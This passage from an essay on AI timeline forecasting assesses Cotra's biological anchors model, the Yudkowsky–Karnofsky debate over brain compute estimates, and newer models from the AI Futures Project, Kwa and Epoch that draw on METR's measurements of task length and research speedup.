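Errors in the other growth rates could have distorted the forecast even more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier prediction contests. Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the computing requirement halving every 1.6 years. The model's median still moved to about 2090, because they expected computing prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the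 largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. Their forecast of $35 million for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was already too low in 2023.

Cotra forecast the size of training runs much better, partly because two errors cancelled out. Her 2020 inputs imply a largest run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and Grok 4, released that year, used about 5 × 10^26. But after she corrected the price of computing, $1 billion would have bought nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about eight times what Grok 4 used.

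Social pressure may also have influenced the judgment calls. In her 2022 update, Cotra wrote that a large revision would make her earlier views look less reasonable, which gave her a reason to move slowly. She also noted pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends expected AI soon. These pressures don't prove that she chose inputs to produce a respectable date, and in 2020 she had few studies of algorithmic progress to choose from.

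Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, defended the report differently in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the report only set a limit on how long AI was likely to take, an earlier arrival would not count against it. Training one enormous model with the methods of 2020 is a brute-force approach, so any better idea should make AI arrive sooner. But Cotra said the model's results were roughly her overall view in 2020, so readers had good reason to treat 2050 as a forecast.

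Researchers could measure Cotra's error in the growth rate within a few years, but they can't tell how wrong her training requirement was until someone trains a transformative model. If algorithms improved threefold a year after 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times her median for the lifetime anchor but about 1/80 of her median for short tasks.

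## Can the brain tell us how much computing AI needs?

A brain estimate can suggest how much computing would be enough for human-level AI if developers knew how to use it well, but not how much they will need with the methods they have, so it isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky went further in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that forecasters should discard such estimates. So far he looks right that Cotra's dates were too late, but he also expected existing methods to stop improving soon after GPT-3, and they kept improving.

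### Yudkowsky's case against brain figures

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a brain estimate is one fixed number, while the computing AI needs depends on what its builders know. He imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, to illustrate how far the requirement could fall. Such a computer ran at roughly 10^8 operations per second, a millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Nobody knows whether that textbook could exist, but no measurement of the brain rules it out.

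Yudkowsky also argued that brains and AI systems use computing too differently to compare, and he used energy as an analogy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, drew about 150,000 watts in 1945, so by that reasoning human-level AI should have arrived in the 1940s. People reject the energy comparison because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they would reject the computing comparison too if they knew as much about how brains and future AI systems compute.

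For the same reason, Yudkowsky doubted that choosing a better biological quantity would help. He recalled someone on the internet who, around 2006, added up the computation of every brain in evolutionary history, got about 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky thought this figure was predictably too high, because researchers would surely find something more efficient than evolution's blind search. He thought Cotra made the same mistake in her training estimate.

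Karnofsky replied that he would take an energy forecast seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more energy, if it started succeeding at vision and speech as its energy use approached the brain's, and if no better measure were available. Computing meets these conditions much better than energy does. Among recent language models, for example, training compute explains most of the difference in performance at the frontier. The energy comparison therefore shows that a forecast needs more than a resource that both systems use, but it doesn't show that computing is as poor a guide as energy.

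Insects and spiders are a harder case for Karnofsky. Yudkowsky pointed out that if computing power were the main obstacle, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders. Five years before Cotra's report, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, noted in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015) that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain long before, but nobody could build tiny robots that found their own energy and built homes together in the wild. A honeybee has about a million neurons, so at Moravec's 1,000 instructions per neuron its brain performs 10^9 operations per second. A desktop computer in 2005 was five times as fast. Part of the difficulty is building the bee's body, but the example still shows that most of the work can remain after a computer matches a brain's speed.

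### Why the brain's figure isn't a minimum

A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. From this, neuroscientists derive the "100-step rule" that anything a brain does as quickly as recognizing a face can take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once. A modern chip can do a billion steps in sequence each second.

A chip's speed gives it an advantage that the brain can't match by adding neurons. A chip 1,000 times as fast as a slow processor can do the work of 1,000 of them by taking their tasks in turn, but 1,000 slow processors often can't replace the chip, because many calculations need the result of the previous step. Yudkowsky gives the example of a computer that takes only 100 steps a second. To run a spreadsheet, it might need a billion processors, mostly to look up stored answers it has no time to calculate,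 even though the spreadsheet itself doesn't require that much computing. The brain may likewise use many of its operations to make up for its slowness.

Neurons are also imprecise. A network of them could add two 16-bit numbers exactly, but it would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors.

Yudkowsky added that the brain uses about 500,000 times as much energy as the theoretical minimum for its computation. Jacob Cannell countered in the comments on the essay that the brain is already about as efficient as a practical conventional computer can be. The dispute matters little here, because a brain could waste energy on each operation without performing more operations than it needs.

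Chess supports Yudkowsky's argument. Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, about 1/1,500,000 of Moravec's estimate for the whole brain. It works by examining positions quickly and exactly, something neurons do badly.

Language models fit the argument less well. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each does most of its work in parallel, so producing one token takes a few hundred large steps in sequence. That is much closer to the limit in the 100-step rule than to the number of steps a chess program takes. Later models that reason before answering make more use of the chip's advantage. A 96-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs nearly a million layers in sequence.

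So the brain's computing power isn't a minimum for human-level AI, though the first such AI might still need more than a brain, as Yudkowsky accepted.

### Could engineers be much worse than evolution?

The imaginary Moravec in Yudkowsky's dialogue has a good reply. Evolution has no foresight, but it produced human intelligence in a brain that, by Moravec's 1988 estimate, performs 10^13 operations per second. Engineers with that much computing power should be able to work out how to use it. They might be clumsy and need 10 or 100 times as much, but even needing 1,000 times as much would delay them by only about ten years under Moore's law.

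Yudkowsky answered that the error could as easily be in the opposite direction. In the dialogue, the estimate puts human-level AI in 2010, so an error of a factor of 1,000 either way would move the date to 2000 or 2020. A range that wide might include the right date by luck.

The reply that engineers are within a factor of 1,000 of the brain has held up well for running an AI. A language model that needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s uses only twice Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain, and such models do much expert work. Engineers look worse on training. At 10^13 operations per second, a brain performs 10^22 operations in 30 years, and Grok 4's training took about 50,000 times that. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15, the ratio is 500. Grok 4 wasn't human-level, so the true ratio may be higher. For training, the claim therefore holds only if the brain estimate is high and human-level AI doesn't need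 much more training than developers have already done.

### A limit instead of a date

Karnofsky agreed with many criticisms of Cotra's method, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he proposed the more modest use of judging what would be surprising, which he called bounding. Climate models, as he understands them, do what he called pinpointing: they combine best guesses about every major factor into a best guess about the temperature. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to set up the right training. It also treats AI as the product of one enormous training run, which he thought unlikely.

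Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford to train a network ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He would normally take that to mean a 60% to 65% chance of its arrival, but he lowered the figure to 50% because he thought people making such a dramatic prediction had a burden of proof.

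| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he considered reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

None of these dates has passed, but the 50% ceiling for 2036 already looks doubtful, because Crox's corrected date of about 2030 implies a probability above 50%. Using the model to set limits instead of dates doesn't protect a forecast from bad inputs. Karnofsky based the ceiling partly on how little computing developers would have by 2036 if AI needed training on long tasks, so the ceiling relied on the same slow growth rates as Cotra's median.

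Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that a limit holds only if the imagined method would work, and nobody knew whether a given amount of training would produce human-level AI. Karnofsky thought something close to existing methods probably would work, given decades of improvement.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the mathematician and AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained what would justify treating the brain's computing power as an upper limit on what AI needs. AI will match the brain when it has as much computing if the brain's methods are the best possible, and sooner if they are worse. This argument holds only if researchers quickly find the best method for whatever computing they have. It also leaves open which biological quantity to match, and developers have already passed two of the candidates.

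| Biological quantity | Computing | When computers or developers reached it | Human-level AI by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one brain | 10^15 FLOP/s | June 2008 | No |
| Thirty years of one brain | 10^24 FLOP | About early 2022 | No |
| All nervous systems in evolution | 10^41 FLOP | By 2100, on Cotra's projections | Not yet tested |

The first two rows failed as limits on what developers would need, though they may still hold for the best possible design. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, the brain shows that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show how to build one.

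Evolution provides a stronger limit, because repeating it would take much less understanding. Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, used it in the comments to dismiss the highest estimates of what AI needs. Even this limit isn't firm, because Cotra's figure leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment, and evolution may have been lucky.

### Did a new kind of AI make the estimates irrelevant?

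Yudkowsky expected Cotra's calculation to fail because AI methods would change. He suspected that GPT-style models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even if scaled up to the size of a brain. Further progress would then need a method that used computing differently, and her estimates wouldn't apply to it.

That hasn't happened. Models descended from GPT-3 now complete programming tasks that take a professional a day. In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander concluded that the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted had not occurred, though he found two breaks in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra knew about. The length of the tasks AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, as developers began letting models reason at length before answering. Alexander thought this second change mattered but was too small to overturn Cotra's approach.

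By a looser standard, Yudkowsky was right. He wrote that even a modest change would spoil Cotra's estimates if it cut the computing needed by much more than half every two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token, although he didn't expect much from it. Many leading models now use it, and better methods together have cut the computing needed by about a factor of three a year.

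He has also been right so far that developers wouldn't train the giant network in Cotra's calculation. Training that network, with its 3 × 10^14 parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^31 FLOP, 20,000 times as much as the largest known training run.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's rate of progress against the past. If better methods only halved the computing needed for a given result every two or three years, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2, from 2019, using 2017 methods and about twice the computing. They should also have been able to play professional-level Go using 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing. He found both implausible. A faster rate largely solves the problem in the first case. If the computing needed halves every eight months, matching GPT-2 with 2017 methods takes eight times as much.

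The Go example is more difficult, because extra computing may not make an old method work at all, as the chess programs of 1995 showed. Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that each method works well over a limited range of computing power, and that new methods mainly extend the range. If so, progress can look smooth as long as a new method arrives before the old one reaches its limit. That has happened since 2020, but a brain estimate doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

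### Uninformative or too late?

In the dialogue, Cotra's defenders accuse Yudkowsky of inconsistency for calling her estimate worthless while claiming to know that it is too high. He admitted that they had a point and separated his claims. He thought the method provided very little information about when AI would arrive, but he had other reasons for thinking 2050 was too late. In 2025 he summarized his position in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* as "You don't know, I don't know", adding that, if pressed for a direction, he would say Cotra's timelines were too long.

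He expected AI before 2050 because researchers look for the cheapest and fastest route. He thought either existing methods would succeed early, or someone would find a better one in the three decades before Cotra's median. Alexander credits this reasoning, since existing methods have advanced much faster than Cotra expected. But her method could still be informative even though its dates were too late, because a forecast with a known error can be corrected.

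A better test is whether forecasters who didn't use brain estimates did worse. In 2017, eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute drew curves showing when they expected human-level AI. The philosopher Toby Ord reported the results in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, these personal judgments will have been more accurate than the detailed model Cotra published three years later. But eight people are a small sample, and some of them may have had brain estimates in mind.

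Yudkowsky's own record isn't clearly better than Cotra's. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030, although Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky wasn't entirely serious. If transformative AI arrives in 2040, a forecast of 2030 and one of 2050 will be equally far off.

Yudkowsky also suspected that Cotra's date of 2050 came more from what sounded reasonable than from any calculation. He cited the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, which is where Cotra's median was in 2020. Karnofsky replied that people who used her report reached very different dates, from less than 15 years away to his own estimate of 40. Earlier forecasts fit the rule only loosely. Over about 20 years, Moravec moved his date from 2010 to 2028 and then to 2040, but Kurzweil kept his at 2029, and Cotra moved hers ten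 years closer.

### Why the misses went in opposite directions

Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s were too early, and Cotra's looks too late. Misses in both directions might mean brain estimates contain no useful information, or that other inputs caused the errors. One way to find out is to keep the brain estimate at 10^15 FLOP/s and vary the other inputs.

| How the forecaster uses 10^15 FLOP/s | Date |
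|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's speed | 2008 |
| A training run matches 30 years of one brain | About 2022 |
| Cotra's medium tasks, with threefold yearly progress in methods | 2032 |
| Cotra's medium tasks, with her slower progress | 2048 |

The same brain estimate gives dates for human-level AI that are 40 years apart, and changing the estimate moves the date much less. A brain estimate ten times as high raises Cotra's training compute requirement about 60-fold, because a larger network also needs more training examples. That delays the forecast date by about four and a half years if effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and by less than two years if it grows 10.7-fold.

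So the misses are mainly evidence against the other inputs. This only partly defends brain estimates, because it also means the estimates had little effect on the forecast date. The date depended far more on what forecasters chose to compare with the brain and how fast they assumed AI methods would improve.

Alexander takes the corrected date of about 2030 as a sign that most of Cotra's model was sound, though he says its choice of anchors may have been lucky. But the date matches only what many forecasters now believe, since transformative AI has not yet arrived.

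Those beliefs aren't independent of the model either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for short timelines, recalled changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if people can get 2030 or 2050 from the same method, their intuition probably comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuition. Muehlhauser had noticed a similar problem in 2015. Hardware extrapolations agreed with surveys of experts, but Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts were so well known that they might have influenced the experts' answers.

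### From evolution toward a single brain

Shulman thought AI would probably need at least as much computing as an insect's brain, but less than evolution used. That leaves a wide range. Estimates of training computing based on the whole of evolution are 17 orders of magnitude higher than those based on one brain's lifetime.

Yudkowsky suggested a way to use that range, although he still considered both ends bad anchors. When people know almost nothing about intelligence, the way to produce it with the least computing might be to repeat evolution. As they learn more, the computing required falls toward that of a single brain. He thought training by backpropagation had already cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected it to fall further.

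AI has developed that way so far. The largest known training run used less than 1,000 times a brain's lifetime total, and models trained with less computing than that run do a large share of expert work. Cotra's medium-task estimate, which assumed 2020 methods, was more than 10 billion times the brain's total. Taking Yudkowsky's suggestion seriously in 2020 would have given a forecaster a reason to choose a lower figure, but no way to calculate how much lower or how soon developers would reach it.

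## Which old mistakes could today's timeline models repeat?

Today's timeline models could repeat all three old mistakes, though in milder forms. Most have replaced the brain estimate with a measure of AI itself, such as the length of the tasks it completes or how much it speeds up programmers. But nobody has verified what task length or speedup is enough for human-level AI. The models also assume that software improves along a fairly smooth curve, and they represent AI's abilities with a single number. Their main advantage is that forecasters now publish updates every few months and grade their own predictions, so some errors show up quickly.

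### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from doing all of a company's coding to superintelligence within a year. Its members include Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier reworked Cotra's spreadsheet. In December 2025 the group replaced the model behind the scenario with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

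The new model first forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Like Cotra's model, it compares the effective compute that developers have with the amount they need. Cotra's model based the amount needed on the brain, while the new one bases it on measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before AI usually fails at it. The forecast then takes four steps.

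1. Extrapolate the growth in task length.
2. Guess how long a task an Automated Coder would have to complete.
3. Convert that length into effective compute, using the past relationship between the two.
4. Project effective compute forward, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help that AI gives researchers.

The group runs this repeatedly with different inputs to get a range of dates. It then estimates how quickly AI would learn to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher. At that point AI becomes a "Superhuman AI Researcher" and can do AI research without people. A later milestone is AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work.

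The group thought that by 2025 task length was better evidence than the brain about how much computing AI needs. It still credited brain-based forecasts with a "surprisingly good track record". But its short history of those forecasts repeats the mistaken claim that in 1988 Moravec predicted AI for 2010.

Rebuilding the model changed the forecasts more than new data did. With median inputs, the AI 2027 model had put a milestone slightly stronger than the Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028. The December model gave 2032, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. After that, the dates moved earlier again.

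| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept up the fast trend in task length, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. The one-year figure is a judgment, since no one can measure the required length until an Automated Coder exists.

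### Which task length or speedup is enough?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in using task length as an anchor. Nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling gets easier than the last. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing the AI Futures Model's input for this could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

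Task length also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and take a person years or even decades. For 90% reliability on the same kind of work, it predicted task lengths of only hours or days. If an Automated Coder needs a task length of one year, whether AI has already reached that level could depend entirely on the reliability required.

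The August version of the AI Futures Model therefore added two other anchors: the speedup that AI gives programmers at leading AI companies and the revenue of the leading company. Each forecaster weighted the three anchors, with the most weight on the speedup.

A simple version of the speedup anchor shows how the forecast works. A speedup of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the gain is the speedup minus 1, and the model assumes that this gain grows exponentially. If the speedup is u today and an Automated Coder would provide U, the wait is

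D × log2((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where D is the time the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 today, a required speedup of 20, and a doubling time of five months. The gain then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

| Inputs | Doublings | Wait in months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
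| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required speedup of 200 instead of 20 | 7.6 | 38 | October 2029 |
| Growth half as fast | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |
| Growth a tenth as fast | 4.2 | 212 | 2044 |
| Speedup today of 1.04 instead of 2 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Speedup today of 4, doubling time of 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |

A required speedup ten times as high delays the forecast date by 17 months, while growth a tenth as fast delays it by almost 16 years. Even halving the growth rate delays the date more than the tenfold increase in the requirement does. Brain-based forecasts were also more sensitive to the growth rate than to the requirement. If the required speedup were a tenth as high, at 2, AI would already have reached it, according to Kokotajlo's estimate.

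The last two rows use reported figures for how much AI speeds up programmers. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The choice between these figures moves the date by about three years, even though both are estimates of an effect that already exists.

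The growth rate is also uncertain. The speedup appears to rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months across Anthropic's surveys, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. The AI Futures Project lowered the implied growth rate because the model in the second survey was unusually strong, and this adjustment produced the 3.5 months in the table. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the small sample and the wording, among other things, and its earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Kokotajlo partly allowed for these problems by using lower figures than the staff reported.

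Revenue is easier to measure but less directly connected to ability. The leading company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. But a forecaster still has to guess how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in. Revenue growth may also slow. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic seems to have caused the recent acceleration and might slow down now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

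All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. But one person's guesses about three anchors aren't independent, and all three versions use the same projections of computing growth. The group admitted that its members might have chosen inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple speedup model before he set his inputs for the full one.

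### A simpler model and a brain-based one

Kwa built a model with eight inputs, where the AI Futures Model has 33, and spent about 15 hours on it. It leaves out task length and estimates when AI will be able to do 99% of the work of AI research and development. The share of the work that AI can do, f, depends on effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

C is the available computing power and S is the efficiency of the methods, so C × S is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly the share of work it can do rises after that.

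Automation then feeds back into research. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest and finish 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. They work twice as fast when AI does half the work and 100 times as fast when it does 99%. Efficiency improves at the rate

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β),

where L is the number of human researchers, α and ζ set how much extra labor and computing help, and β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

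Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do 25% to 50% of the work. Computing was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

This model also has a compute requirement that nobody has verified. Under its formula, going from half the work to 99% of it takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2, so the multiplier is between 1,000 and 240 million. At 13-fold growth a year, reaching it takes 2.7 to 7.5 years.

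When Kwa varied the inputs one at a time, the date depended most on v, the speed of automation, and β, how steeply difficulty rises. The balance between labor and computing mattered much less, because both grow quickly in the model. The date fell after 2036 only when both v and β were near the pessimistic end of their ranges. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

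That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. As METR says, the inputs are educated guesses drawn from other timeline models and asking around. Varying the inputs within the guessed ranges can't reveal an error that all the models share. Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier data, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost nothing to test it on.

Epoch AI's GATE model still bases its compute requirement on the brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, GATE sets the training compute for human-level AI using the Biological Anchors method and, like Davidson's model, includes AI speeding up its own development. It also includes feedback from AI's effects on the wider economy to AI progress. With median inputs, it gives a date of 2034.

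GATE therefore has the same problem of choosing an anchor as Cotra's model, but a wrong choice now shifts the forecast by fewer years. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, setting the requirement ten times too low makes the forecast 11 months too early, compared with three to five years at the growth rates Bostrom assumed. Cotra's requirements for short and medium tasks differ by a factor of 3,000, so choosing one over the other moves the date by about three years. These figures hold only while growth stays that fast.

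### Does software improve smoothly?

The trends that timeline models extrapolate have already changed speed. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI's abilities, and attributed it to models that reason before answering. A smooth extrapolation from data before those models existed would have underestimated the speed of progress.

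Progress could also slow down. Kwa notes that developers have kept AI improving by finding new uses for computing power, first training on text, then training with feedback, then letting models work longer on each answer. Finding one or two more might be enough to keep the trend going. But extending the trend in a model means assuming that developers will find them in time, much as Moravec assumed that software would keep pace with hardware.

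Unlike Moravec's and Cotra's forecasts, the AI Futures Model allows software progress to accelerate as AI takes over research, but it still seems to have underestimated the acceleration. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration.

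Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. After METR's report, all the forecasters expected one in 2027, and they put the chance of AI able to do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

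The new dates came from several methods. Extending recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the model runs in which AI sped up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 times in May moved the date later, because the speedup was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs kept earlier.

Keeping only the runs that fit assumes the model was right and some of its inputs were wrong, but a result with a probability below 4% could also mean the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation but reached no firm conclusion, so the February date deserves less trust than its precision suggests.

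The evidence behind the revision is also hard to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

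The published estimates are also consistent with a much smaller effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9x speedup, with a range of 1.1x to 2.9x under other choices of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it would account for a speedup of about 1.3x under the all-developer estimate, compared with 1.7x under the central one.

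### One number for many abilities

Today's timeline models still reduce AI's abilities to one number, as Moravec did when he rated robots and brains in MIPS and later forecasters did with training compute or effective compute. In its August update, the AI Futures Project called it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines what AI can do, and it changed its website to show the Epoch Capabilities Index by default. But in the project's model, the index rises by a fixed number of points each time effective compute grows tenfold, so it is still effective compute on a different scale.

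A single number works well if abilities rise together. They have risen together in many tests, but AI in 2026 is much better at well-defined tasks than at open-ended ones such as running a café. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. It was higher than the estimate for all developers, which METR said could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, models with the same score can differ in how useful they are.

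The AI Futures Model also extrapolates from AI's skill at AI research to its skill at everything else, a step the group described as very rough. This resembles Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain, because both forecasters studied the part that was easiest to measure and scaled up from it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that many people who forecast later dates disagree with the model on this point. They think AI could do all AI research and still lack data from other fields, and METR's findings about Anthropic can't settle that. Lifland shares part of this concern. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and he sets his own dates later than the model's partly because data may be scarce.

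### The case for later dates

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a large part of the explanation, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt's model of research progress implies that doubling the usual compute for experiments would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, even without extra help from AI. Anthropic had good reason to provide that extra compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of more experiments.

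Another of Tadepalli's arguments concerns how much AI speeds up each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. A speedup of 7 would be enough to explain most of the acceleration, but Tadepalli calculates that it would also mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. These figures fit a rule in which making everyone s times as fast is worth having s^2 times as many people, since extra people add less than extra speed. Under that rule, a speedup of 7 is worth having 49 times as many people, so about 2% of the staff with the models could do as much as the full staff without them.

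When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, keeping 60% of the staff corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3, which Tadepalli calculates would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison probably understates AI's contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already helping researchers, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 7 shows that the estimated speedup depends heavily on how the question is asked.

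Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, also expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is probably a broader milestone than automated AI research, so Erdil and Kokotajlo could both be right about their own dates.

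Informed opinion therefore still varies widely. Cotra, whose median in 2020 was 2050, described an extreme early case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli and Erdil give reasons or odds against relying on that calculation.

### Forecasts that people can grade

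Most early forecasters gave a single date. At the end of 2025, Lifland put the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. A range of almost 60 years is of limited use to a planner, but it shows how much the model leaves uncertain. Lifland had also learned from experience to set his dates later than a model's output to allow for mistakes he hadn't found.

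The AI Futures Project also checks its predictions early enough to revise its forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario was right about the spread of automated coding in early 2026. It was wrong about China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and it overestimated how much the public would be thinking about AI.

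Other forecasts from the same period usually underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, but AI experts and Todd himself did too. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

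These grades mainly test the growth rate, the largest source of error in Cotra's forecast. They don't test whether an Automated Coder needs a speedup of 20 or whether an AI that can do AI research can soon do everything else. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow development, a late arrival won't show whether the model was wrong.
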